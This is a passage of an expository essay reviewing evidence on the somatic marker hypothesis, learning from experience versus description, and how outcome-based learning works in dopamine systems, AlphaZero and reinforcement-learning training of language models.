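Even if the players' skin responded before every bad choice, the response, like the nurses' worry, might accompany the decision without influencing it. Skin conductance also measures how strongly people react but gives little indication of whether the reaction is pleasant or unpleasant.

The bad decks in the original game also have the largest wins and losses, so players might sweat before drawing from them because more is at stake. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the larger wins and losses instead. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, which they still preferred. The Iowa researchers suggested that these responses could be positive markers. Maia and McClelland point out that some other bodily signal would then have to distinguish good decks from bad ones, and nobody had found one.

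Not everyone who learns the game shows the response. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Crone and others gave 96 students a version of the game and divided them into three groups by how well they played. Only the best third responded more strongly before bad choices than before good ones. The middle third learned the game without showing this difference, though they may have had other bodily reactions that the experiment did not measure.

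The timing of skin responses also poses a problem for the theory. *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision* (Xu and Huang, 2020) reviews a study of 32 postgraduates, most of whom knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before then, their skin responses did not differ between the decks. In another study, healthy players came to prefer the good decks well before their skin responses differed.

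Xu and Huang also summarise a meta-analysis of healthy players. Across 11 studies, people whose skin responded more before they chose did slightly better at the game. The evidence was weaker for the more specific result the theory needs, which is a larger response before bad decks than before good ones. Many studies did not report this comparison, so Xu and Huang suspect that some researchers left out disappointing results. They suggest that reactions to wins and losses matter most early in the game, that anticipation helps in the middle, and that conscious knowledge takes over by the end. This would reconcile some of the findings, but it is a proposal for future experiments.

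Almost all of this evidence comes from one card game. Jarrett (2017), in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test*, reports three experiments by the psychologists Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow that used a different game. Players earned points for each pump of an on-screen balloon, but lost any unbanked points if it burst. They sweated more after a burst, as Damasio would expect, but how much they were sweating at a given moment was unrelated to whether they kept pumping. Jarrett warns against rejecting the theory on one set of studies, though the balloon game was a fair test because each pump is a risky choice that follows recent wins and losses.

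### Choosing with less feedback from the body

A better test is to reduce the signals from the body and see whether choices get worse. Researchers cannot do this thoroughly in healthy people, but some illnesses and injuries come close.

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweating stop working, so the body no longer produces most of the changes that normally go with emotion. In 2004, Heims and colleagues gave the card game to six people with this condition, who did better than the healthy comparison group. Finding no deficit in only six patients would have meant little, but a significant difference in the opposite direction is harder to dismiss. Brain scans of 15 people with the condition had also shown less tissue in two regions that register the state of the body. If the as-if loop relies on those regions, it should have been weaker as well.

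North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people whose spinal cords had been severed at the neck, which blocks most feeling from the body below. They played as well as healthy people. Other results are less clear. Twenty people with damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord did slightly worse than healthy players, but Dunn and colleagues found this result only in conference abstracts. Epilepsy patients with an implant that stimulates the vagus nerve, a main route from the internal organs to the brain, improved more during the game when the implant was on, but their total scores were no better.

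Defenders of the theory can explain the negative results. People with autonomic failure still have feeling in their muscles, and people with spinal injuries still have hormones and facial expressions. Either group might have learned to rely more on the as-if loop. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they leave very little that could count against the theory. Dunn and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a person who had lost both the as-if loop and every route from the body to the brain.

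### When missing emotion helps

Damasio describes a patient with ventromedial damage who drove to an appointment on icy roads. Other drivers hit an icy patch, braked in panic and skidded. The patient remembered not to brake, felt no fear, and drove across.

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, turned this observation into an experiment in 2005, with Bechara and Damasio among them. Fifteen of their participants had damage in brain regions involved in emotion. Another seven had damage elsewhere in the brain, and 19 were healthy. Each began with $20 in play money, which they could exchange for a gift certificate at the end. In each of 20 rounds they could keep a dollar or stake it on the toss of a coin. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so a staked dollar was worth on average

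½ × $0 + ½ × $2.50 = $1.25

Investing is therefore the better choice in every round. A person who always invested would finish with $25 on average and would finish below $20 only by winning seven tosses or fewer, which happens about 13% of the time.

| | Damage to emotion regions | Healthy | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
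| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

The final amounts exaggerate the patients' advantage. At the game's odds, investing in 83.7% of rounds earns about $24.20 on average, and investing in 57.6% earns about $22.90. More than half of the gap in earnings between these patients and the healthy players was therefore due to luck. The difference in how often they invested is more reliable than the difference in what they earned.

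All the groups invested readily at first. The healthy players and the patients with damage elsewhere then grew more cautious, especially after a loss. Most people are similarly cautious and would turn down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150, although the bet is worth $25 on average.

In this game, reacting to a loss can only do harm. The odds of the coin are known and never change, so losing one toss doesn't help the player predict the next one. Anyone who sits out a round after a loss gives up 25 cents on average. In the Iowa game, losses help players learn which decks are bad. All 15 patients with damage to emotion regions had done poorly in the Iowa game, so a weak response to losses may have hurt them there and helped them in the coin game.

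That explanation is probably too simple. A mathematical analysis of the card game, cited by Bechara and colleagues, found that patients with ventromedial damage based their choices mainly on the most recent outcome. In the investment game, patients with damage in much the same area almost completely ignored the most recent outcome. Shiv and colleagues also assumed from the location of the damage that the patients felt less, and did not measure anyone's emotions during the game. They suggest that emotion may work differently when players know the odds than when they have to discover them.

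The patients' success did not extend to life outside the laboratory. An article from Shiv's business school, Stanford GSB (2005), reports his warning that people with such damage typically lose their jobs and their friends. Loewenstein says in Discover's *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?* that the stock market pays people for taking risks, but that doing so can be disastrous in other situations. MindBlog's *The dark side of emotion in decision making* (2011) quotes a companion study in which people dependent on drugs or alcohol also invested and earned more than healthy players, which few people would take as a sign of good judgement in general. Volz and Hertwig (2016) conclude that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that how reasonable their influence is depends on how well they fit the environment.

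### Which version survives

Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 claims that could be called the somatic marker hypothesis. The claims differ over whether people need markers or merely benefit from them, whether markers make decisions faster or more accurate, and at which stage they act. In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, Colombetti (2008) distinguishes a general version, in which bodily states embody preferences and people need these states to decide, from a specific one, in which people need bodily states to consider more than the immediate consequences. She finds the specific version unsupported and the general one too vague to disprove easily in a laboratory.

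Damasio's claims about the brain have held up better than his claims about the body. Dunn and colleagues find reasonable evidence that the brain regions he identified contribute to decisions, but not that they do so by handling signals from the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further, treating his theory as a weaker form of the nineteenth-century idea that we feel afraid because we notice our bodies reacting, and considers the evidence against that idea overwhelming. The card game is also an imperfect measure of how well people make decisions in their lives. About one healthy adult in five does badly at it, and presumably most of them manage their jobs and marriages better than Elliot did. Dunn and colleagues mention one patient with frontal damage who failed the game even though his emotional responses seemed largely normal.

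Emotion may matter at a different point in a decision from the one Damasio emphasised. Linquist and Bartol argue that patients like Elliot can still think of options and compare them, but may lack the feeling that a decision is due or the motivation to carry one out. This would fit the patients who could name the bad decks but kept choosing them. It would also fit Darlene's unease, which made her stop before she knew there was anything to decide.

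The claim that judgement needs a bodily signal at the moment of choice is therefore hard to defend if taken literally. People with little feedback from the heart or the skin played the card game at least as well as healthy people, whereas people with damage to brain regions that help attach value to options usually played it badly and often managed their own lives poorly. A decider seems to need some way of marking options as good or bad based on past outcomes, and Damasio's own as-if loop allows the brain to do this without involving the body each time. The people with little bodily feedback had lived for years with working nerves before losing them, so their results cannot show whether a brain could learn to do this without ever having had a body.

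## What people learn by living through outcomes instead of being told of them

Players of the Iowa Gambling Task learned about the four decks by drawing cards. The experimenter could instead have given them a table of the wins and losses, and anyone able to do the arithmetic could have seen at once which decks were good. People who learn from experience do choose differently from people who are told the outcomes, but they often choose worse, the opposite of what we would expect if judgement came from lived outcomes.

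### One gamble, described and sampled

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between two options. One choice was between 3 points for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of 4 points and a 20% chance of nothing. Each point was worth two cents. The gamble pays 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain option.

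Half the students read a description of the options. The others saw two buttons on a screen, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's option. They could click as often as they liked for free before choosing the button that would decide their pay.

| | Read the description | Sampled the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble | 36% | 88% |
| Chose 3 points for certain | 64% | 12% |

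Psychologists had known since the 1970s that people who read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are. The students who sampled the outcomes instead chose as if the rare one, here a payment of nothing, were less likely than it is. The pattern held in all six problems, and the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

Sampling led more students to the better option in this problem, but it did so in only two of the six. In another problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2 points. The certain loss was slightly better, and 64% of the readers chose it, but only 28% of the samplers did. Twelve of the samplers had seen the big loss less than 10% of the time, and all twelve took the gamble.

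Hertwig and colleagues think this may explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. Parents might read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. The doctor can read the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen. A doctor who had vaccinated 2,000 children would have about an 87% chance of having seen no seizures. That experience would make the risk seem smaller to the doctor without improving the estimate of its size.

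For the students who sampled, only the final choice counted. In an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, every click earned or lost money. Choices across the six problems were very similar in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. Seeing outcomes one at a time therefore seems to matter much more than gaining or losing money on each one.

### How much of the gap is sampling error

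The simplest explanation is that people who sample see too little. The students typically clicked 15 times, or about seven times on each button. The chance of missing an outcome of probability *p* in *n* draws is

chance of missing it = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A person who draws seven times has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10% chance on each draw. One problem offered a 10% chance of 32 points, and 18 of the 25 students who sampled it never saw the 32.

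Larger samples can mislead in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option where one outcome has a 10% chance on each draw, so they see it twice on average. About 392 people will see it once or not at all, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often. More people will underestimate its probability than overestimate it, even if everyone counts correctly.

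According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar hold that this sampling error explains the discrepancy. If so, we would learn about statistics from the experiments but hardly anything about psychology. Someone who has never seen the big loss doesn't know it exists, so they aren't giving it too little weight.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) collects the original data from 80 experimental datasets to see how much of the gap sampling error explains. In total, 4,400 people made over 45,000 choices from experience, and about half as many people made over 31,000 choices from descriptions. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on a measure like the one Hertwig and colleagues used, and 13.4 points on another. The gap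 was about 20 points when one option was certain, but much smaller when both were risky. When people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest single cause of the gap.

Sampling error is not the only cause of the gap between the choices of people who experience outcomes and those of people who are told the odds. Two studies removed sampling error by describing to one person exactly what another had seen, and still found gaps of 5 and 10 points. Other researchers had people draw until their samples matched the true odds, and found gaps of 19 and 23 points. The gap is usually 20 points when people choose between a gamble and a certainty, so these results would mean that sampling error causes between none and about three-quarters of it.

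Both methods have faults. If the first person never saw the 32, the second is offered a choice between nothing for certain and 3 for certain. Everyone takes the 3, so the gap looks too small. In the other method, people have to keep drawing even when they feel they have seen enough. Wulff and colleagues avoided both faults by selecting trials in which people had happened to see nearly the true frequencies. They still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough trials to analyse.

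Memory may explain part of what remains. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of the outcomes students saw predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%. If recent outcomes matter more, rare ones would count for less because they are less likely to have happened recently. But Wulff and colleagues count 21 studies of this question, and only ten found that recent outcomes mattered more. The effect appeared mainly when people could choose when to stop drawing, possibly because they stopped once the latest draws had persuaded them.

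Paying people according to their choices did not measurably change the gap. Stakes may instead affect how long people look before choosing. In one experiment, people who stood to earn ten times as much typically drew 33 times instead of 11, although payment made no clear difference to the number of draws across the pooled data. People also drew more when they could lose something, and in two experiments fearful participants drew more than happy ones. These results fit the weaker reading of the Dreyfus brothers' claim, that caring keeps people attentive, better than the idea that caring itself teaches them.

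### Living through a bad market

A laboratory session lasts about an hour, but people who talk about lived experience usually mean years. Stock markets offer a good test over longer periods, because investors of any age can look up past returns, including those from the 1930s. Economists' standard models assume that investors use all of this information, regardless of when they were born. Stefan Nagel, an economist at Stanford, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) that in these models "data is data", whether a person lived through the Great Depression or only read about it.

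Malmendier and Nagel, in *Depression Babies*, tested the assumption with data on American households from the Survey of Consumer Finances from 1964 to 2007. For each household, they calculated a weighted average of yearly US stock returns, after inflation, since the birth of the head of the household. They estimated from the data how much more weight to give recent years than distant ones. Households that had lived through better returns said they were more willing to take financial risks. They were also more likely to own stocks, and the stock owners among them put more of their savings into stocks.

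Older people differ from younger ones in many ways besides the markets they have seen, so comparing generations at a single date would prove little. Malmendier and Nagel instead looked at how the difference in stock ownership between old and young changed over time. In the 1960s, older people had lived through the Depression, while the young had known mostly good returns. By the early 1980s, the young had known mostly poor returns, while the old had also seen better times. The difference in stock ownership moved with the difference in the returns the two groups had experienced. If age alone were responsible, it should have stayed about the same.

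The analysis also controlled for age, income, wealth and the year of the survey, the last of which removes anything that affected all households at once. Experienced stock returns predicted only stock holding, and experienced bond returns predicted only bond holding. This is evidence against the explanation that good returns made people richer in ways the wealth measure missed, because richer households should hold more of both.

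Malmendier and Nagel use the crash of 2008 to show how large the effect is. Stocks returned about −36% that year, 44.2 points below their long-run average of 8.2%. For someone aged 30 the year has a weight of 6.7%, so it lowers the return that person has experienced by

0.067 × 44.2 ≈ 3 percentage points

By their estimates, this should reduce the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 points, from roughly 20%. The drop should be about 3 points for 60-year-olds, who have more years to average over. For the younger group, the weight on 2008 falls to 3.8% by age 40 and to 1.7% by age 60. These predictions are based on the earlier data and assume that nothing else changes.

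The calculation bases "experience" on a person's year of birth, not on what the person owned. A household with no stocks in 2008 counts as having lived through the crash just as much as one that lost half its savings. The result may therefore reflect worried neighbours and years of gloomy news as much as people's own losses.

The 2011 version of *Depression Babies* reports that people who had lived through poor returns were more pessimistic about future returns. So at least part of the effect is on what people believe, not only on how much risk they like. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old looking at the same market on the same day have the same public record available. If they expect different returns because of when they were born, at least one of them is not making the best use of that record.

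The effect may not hold everywhere. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that the economic growth people had lived through predicted whether they held stocks if they grew up in West Germany, but not if they grew up in the communist East. People from the East had known a market economy only since 1989, which may have been too short for the pattern to form or for researchers to detect it. An experiment can avoid comparing generations. *Description and experience* (2016) used a simulated market based on the Spanish stock index and found that how investors learn about booms and busts affects the risks they take.

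### Real and imagined stakes

People also behave differently when they have something to gain or lose at the moment of choice. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and asked them to make 20 decisions. In each one, they could pay up to £1 to weaken a painful electric shock that another volunteer was about to receive, and a full pound stopped it. The deciders had felt a mild shock themselves, and after each decision they watched the volunteer's hand on video. At the end they could keep whatever money was left, multiplied by a random number from one to ten. The volunteer was in fact working with the experimenters, and the videos were recordings.

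Another 26 people only read about this situation and said what they would do.

| | Real decision | Imagined decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average kept, out of £20 | £12.52 | £1.53 |
| Kept any money at all | 100% | 7% |

FeldmanHall and colleagues described the task to 88 other people, and 74% predicted that people would keep less if the shocks and the money were real, the opposite of what happened.

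The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the groups differed in more than whether the decision was real. The people who imagined the decision had a short written scenario, while the real deciders had met the volunteer and made one choice after another. In a second study, giving people more detail about the imagined situation brought their answers closer to what people really did. So part of what the people who only imagined the decision lacked was information that a fuller description could supply.

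Having something at stake didn't improve the deciders' judgement either, unless good judgement means looking after oneself. It gave them a reason to let somebody else suffer. A personal stake can improve a decision, but it can also distort one, which is why courts disqualify judges who stand to gain from a case.

The psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) tested a decision in which participants gained nothing either way. A machine would shock five mice in a cage unless the participant pressed a button to shock a single mouse in another cage instead. Participants did not know that the shock was fake. About one in six did not press the button. In a separate group of 83 people who only imagined the situation, about one in three said they would do nothing. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people who generally judged actions by their results were more likely to say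 they would press the button, but this preference was not associated with what people did in the laboratory.

In both experiments, people were more willing to cause harm in a real situation than in an imagined one. Their motive was money in the experiment with shocks to a person, and preventing a greater harm in the one with mice. A real situation changes what people do, but whether it improves their judgement depends on which reasons it makes more prominent. In both cases, what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do, which matters when researchers put such dilemmas to language models.

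### What other people's outcomes teach

People can learn from their colleagues' mistakes as well as from what happens to them. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) uses ten years of records from 71 heart surgeons who were taking up a new technique, covering more than 6,500 operations. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes.

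Surgeons learned comparatively little from their own failed operations, which are about as clear a case of lived consequence as there is. KC, Staats and Gino argue that surgeons can blame their own failures on the patient's condition or bad luck, but have less reason to make excuses for a colleague and so look for the mistake. This explanation is plausible, although surgical records contain only results, not how surgeons accounted for them. Surgeons who had more successes of their own, or more failures by colleagues to learn from, learned better from their own failures.

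But learning from colleagues' failures was different from learning from a book, because the surgeons did the same operation themselves and could presumably picture what had gone wrong. They also had something at stake in their next case, even if they had not suffered the consequences of a colleague's mistake.

People can also learn fear from others. *Learned fear of "unseen" faces* (Olsson and Phelps, 2004) compared three ways of learning that a particular face meant a shock. Some participants received mild shocks when they saw the face, others watched someone else receive them, and a third group was only told that the face predicted a shock. When the face appeared again in plain view, all three groups sweated more, by similar amounts.

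The groups differed when the face appeared so briefly before another picture replaced it that participants were not aware of seeing it. People who had received the shocks still reacted, as did people who had watched someone else receive them, but people who had only been told about them did not. Being told produced a fear response only if people could consciously recognise what they had been warned about. Watching another person suffer taught people something closer to what they would have learned from their own pain.

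The instruction in this experiment was a bare warning, which is only one kind of description. The experiment doesn't show how a reader would react to a detailed account of someone else's ordeal, and written text contains many of these. Skin conductance is also a limited measure, because a reaction to an unseen face doesn't necessarily improve a person's decisions.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this remark. People tend to avoid a choice that has turned out badly, so they stop finding out what it is really like.

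Suppose 100 people choose every day between a familiar option that always pays £5 and a new one that is equally likely to pay £12 or nothing. The new option pays £6 on average, so it is the better choice. Everyone tries it once, and from then on each person picks whichever option has paid them more on average.

On the first day, about 50 people get £12 and 50 get nothing. If each of them takes that one result as an estimate of what the new option is worth, the average estimate is exactly right:

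(50 × £12 + 50 × £0) ÷ 100 = £6

The 50 who got nothing now go back to the familiar option. It pays £5 every time, so they never have a reason to leave it, and they will go on believing that the new option is worth nothing. The other 50 try again. About 25 of them get another £12, and their estimate stays at £12. The remaining 25 get nothing this time, which brings their estimate down to £6. The average estimate across all 100 people is now

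(50 × £0 + 25 × £6 + 25 × £12) ÷ 100 = £4.50

As a group, they now rate the better option below the familiar one, even though none of them has forgotten anything or made an arithmetic mistake. This happens because people who were lucky on the first day keep choosing the new option and soon learn that £12 was too high an estimate, but those who were unlucky stop choosing it and never correct their estimate of zero. On the third day, about 12 more people will have drawn nothing twice, and they will stop choosing it too. Each person who stops misses out on £1 a day on average.

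It would help if everyone had to try the new option twice before deciding, because only about 25 would draw nothing both times and give up at that point. But a learner who lost a month's wages on the first try would presumably be less willing to try again than one who lost £5, even if the odds were the same. Damasio's negative markers could add to this reluctance, since they remove an option before the person has properly considered it.

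The free clicks in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues avoided the problem, because people lost no money on an unlucky draw and could click again. Wulff and colleagues also describe experiments in which people choose one option and then see what the other would have paid. The 50 people who gave up would learn the truth this way without further risk, much as the chess network learned from scores for moves that players had rejected. Outside the laboratory, the nearest substitute is usually other people's results. If the 100 people had compared their results at the end of the first day, even the unlucky ones would have known that the new option was worth about £6.

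## How outcomes become learned value in brains and in machines

In the hot stove example, each person found out the same day how a choice had turned out. Most outcomes take longer. A blood culture takes a day and an investment can take years, and many things happen in the meantime, any of which might have been a sign of the outcome. To do better next time, a learner has to connect the outcome with the situations that led up to it.

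### How a warning moves earlier

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a method for doing this, called temporal-difference learning. They based it partly on data about how animals learn to predict events. The learner keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out from each situation. Whenever one situation leads to another, the learner corrects the estimate for the earlier one:

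V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- *s* is the present situation and *s′* is the one that follows it.
- V(s) is the value of *s*, the learner's current estimate of all the reward still to come from there. V(s′) is the same estimate for the next situation.
- *r* is the reward that arrives between *s* and *s′*. It is negative if something bad happens.
- γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 1 they count in full.
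- α (alpha), also from 0 to 1, is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.
- The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value of *s*.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus what the learner now expects, minus what it expected before.

Suppose that on some ward a falling temperature is always followed by blotchy skin, and blotchy skin by a serious infection, which counts as a reward of −10. There are no other rewards, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and both values start at zero. With the first baby, nothing happens to the value of the falling temperature, because the learner does not yet expect anything bad from blotchy skin. Then the infection arrives and the episode ends, so there is no further value to add:

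V(blotchy skin) = 0 + 0.5 × [−10 + 0 − 0] = −5

With the second baby, the temperature falls and the skin turns blotchy. The learner now expects trouble from blotchy skin, so the earlier sign gets worse too:

V(falling temperature) = 0 + 0.5 × [0 + (−5) − 0] = −2.5

The learner makes this correction before the second baby's infection appears. The warning has moved one step earlier, and it continues to grow:

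| After | Falling temperature | Blotchy skin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 baby | 0 | −5 |
| 2 babies | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 babies | −5 | −8.75 |
| 4 babies | −6.875 | −9.375 |

Both values approach −10. If γ were 0.9, the earlier value would approach −9 instead. If only one such night in five ended in infection, and the learning rate were small, both values would settle near −2.

These values affect behaviour only if the learner prefers actions that lead to situations with higher values. A negative value then has much the same effect as one of Damasio's negative markers, but the rule doesn't require a body.

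### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared temporal-difference learning with recordings from the dopamine neurons of monkeys. A monkey that touched a lever when a small light came on received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired briefly after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below its usual level at the moment the juice would normally have come.

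The prediction error changes in the same way. It is positive when juice comes unexpectedly, zero when fully expected juice arrives, and negative when expected juice does not arrive. The light also produces a positive error, because it comes without warning and raises the expected amount of juice.

The theory also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and the prediction error is zero. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during this kind of training, and the rats did learn about the added cue. This is stronger evidence than the recordings because the researchers changed the signal and learning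 changed with it.

Other laboratories have repeated the basic finding in several species, but it applies best to good outcomes. The neurons that Schultz and colleagues recorded did not fire in this way when a monkey felt a puff of air on its hand or tasted salt water, and very few responded to signs of something unpleasant. The original evidence is therefore weakest for outcomes like the infection in the worked example. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, found a separate group of dopamine neurons in mice that signals a prediction error for danger. Suppressing these signals impaired fear learning and stimulating them improved it, but the mice did not need these neurons to learn about rewards. The equation uses a single positive or negative number, whereas the brain seems to handle threats and rewards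 at least partly through different pathways.

The timing doesn't fit the theory perfectly either. In its simplest versions, the dopamine response to the cue should grow as the response to the reward shrinks. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, a 2017 study of mice, found that the response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks of training to develop.

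A more recent experiment challenges the idea that each experience teaches a fixed amount. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn this, while mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half, although one had about ten times as many trials. Mice that learned to fear a shock showed the same pattern. In the standard rule, the learning rate α does not depend on the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues propose that a reward instead makes the brain look back for whatever came before it.

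Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward, which is hard to explain if dopamine signals only errors in predicting value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either substantially improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it. Engineers can keep using the temporal-difference rule either way, but if brains turn out to learn differently, a machine's use of the rule will be weaker evidence that machines and brains learn alike.

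### AlphaZero's judgement of a position

Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network on scores from a strong engine. AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program, learned without such scores. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started with random moves and the rules of each game, and within 24 hours of training it played chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

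AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces two results. One is a probability for each move, and the other is the position's value, a single number estimating how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to choose moves while the program plays against itself. After each game, the training program adjusts the network so that its value for each position is closer to the actual result, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If a certain kind of position led to 60 wins, 20 draws and 20 losses in 100 games, the network would learn to value it at about

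(60 × 1 + 20 × 0 + 20 × −1) ÷ 100 = 0.4

AlphaZero compares its value for each position with the final result of the game. This differs slightly from temporal-difference learning, which compares it with the value of the next position. The final result is a crude measure of how good each position was. If a player makes 40 good moves and then loses through one blunder, every position in the game is labelled a loss. Training still works because AlphaZero plays so many games that the misleading labels average out.

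The value estimate has several of the properties expected of a signal about consequences. AlphaZero learns it from the outcomes of games, applies it to new positions, and uses it before choosing a move. The outcomes are also lived in a limited sense, since the program learns from its own games. But it plays both sides, so every game that isn't a draw is both a win and a loss for the same network, and it can never lose more games than it wins.

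Its judgement is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that although the same design learned all three games, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Training a language model on results

Reinforcement learning for language models first relied on human raters, who compared answers. Developers trained a second network to predict which answers the raters would prefer, then trained the language model to write answers that this network scored highly. Since about 2023, developers have also used tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

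One common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training program rescales these differences, then makes everything in the correct attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

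The difficulty is that each attempt gets only one score, however long it is. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on this problem, Zhang (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average to answer a hard competition question. Attempts are longer still when models work as agents, using software tools over many turns. In one set of programming tasks, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes a bad mistake on turn 3 and does everything else correctly, its good steps receive the same penalty as the mistake. A pass or fail provides at most one bit of information about the entire attempt, whereas in pretraining the model gets a correction at every token.

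A learned critic is a value function that estimates the chance of success at each point in the task, so that feedback can come sooner. If the estimate falls from 60% to 20% after the agent deletes a file, the training program can give that step a score of −0.4 without waiting for the task to end. This score is the temporal-difference error again, with no reward yet and γ set to 1. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes a system by Xi and colleagues that uses such estimates to judge whether an agent's actions bring it closer to its goal. But the critic usually learns from the same few final scores, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) notes that this makes it hard for critics to compare individual actions reliably.

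Developers can also have people or another model score each step. Or they can restart the agent from a particular step many times and count how often it completes the task. *TRACE* (2026) notes that such methods often require extra labels, extra attempts or a separate critic, all of which take money or computing time. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model review a finished attempt and work out which steps mattered.

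Zhang uses a small mathematical example to show the limits of learning from past records. An agent uses tool A on half its tasks and tool B on the other half, and always succeeds. Tool A might have worked on every task, while tool B would have failed on the tasks where the agent used A, or the reverse might be true. If something missing from the record determined which tool the agent used, both possibilities would leave the same record, so the record couldn't show which tool is better. Someone would have to restore the original situation and try the other tool, which is possible in a simulation but usually not on a hospital ward.

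There is no single best solution yet. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that smaller models benefit from rewards for intermediate stages and from more exploration, while larger models learn faster with simpler rewards.

### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks human emotion may act as a value function. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man spoke well and did fine on tests, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that people may need them to act effectively.

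Sutskever also used the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. New drivers immediately notice how badly they are doing and how unsure they feel, and they correct themselves without anyone scoring each trip. Language models need far more practice. When Patel asked whether a model might pick up something like a value function from pretraining, Sutskever thought it possible but not obvious.

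The brain-damage case is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sutskever retold it from memory, and the injury could have harmed emotion and decision-making separately, as with Elliot. Such patients also do not necessarily lose all emotion. Those in the Iowa experiments still reacted to wins and losses, and lacked only the response before drawing a card.

That detail fits Sutskever's idea better than the story he told, because a value function anticipates rewards rather than registering them. But some of those patients knew which decks were bad and still drew from them, so they had an estimate of value and did not act on it. A chess program cannot have this problem, because its software turns values into moves automatically. People evidently need some further connection between knowing that an option is bad and avoiding it, which the comparison with a value function leaves out.

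Sutskever's account also conflates two parts of reinforcement learning. The reward determines what counts as good, and the value function is what the learner works out from experience about how to get it. If evolution built in our dislike of pain, that dislike is closer to a reward than to a value function. A new driver's sense that they are taking a bend badly seems more like a learned value, since it depends on knowing how cars behave.

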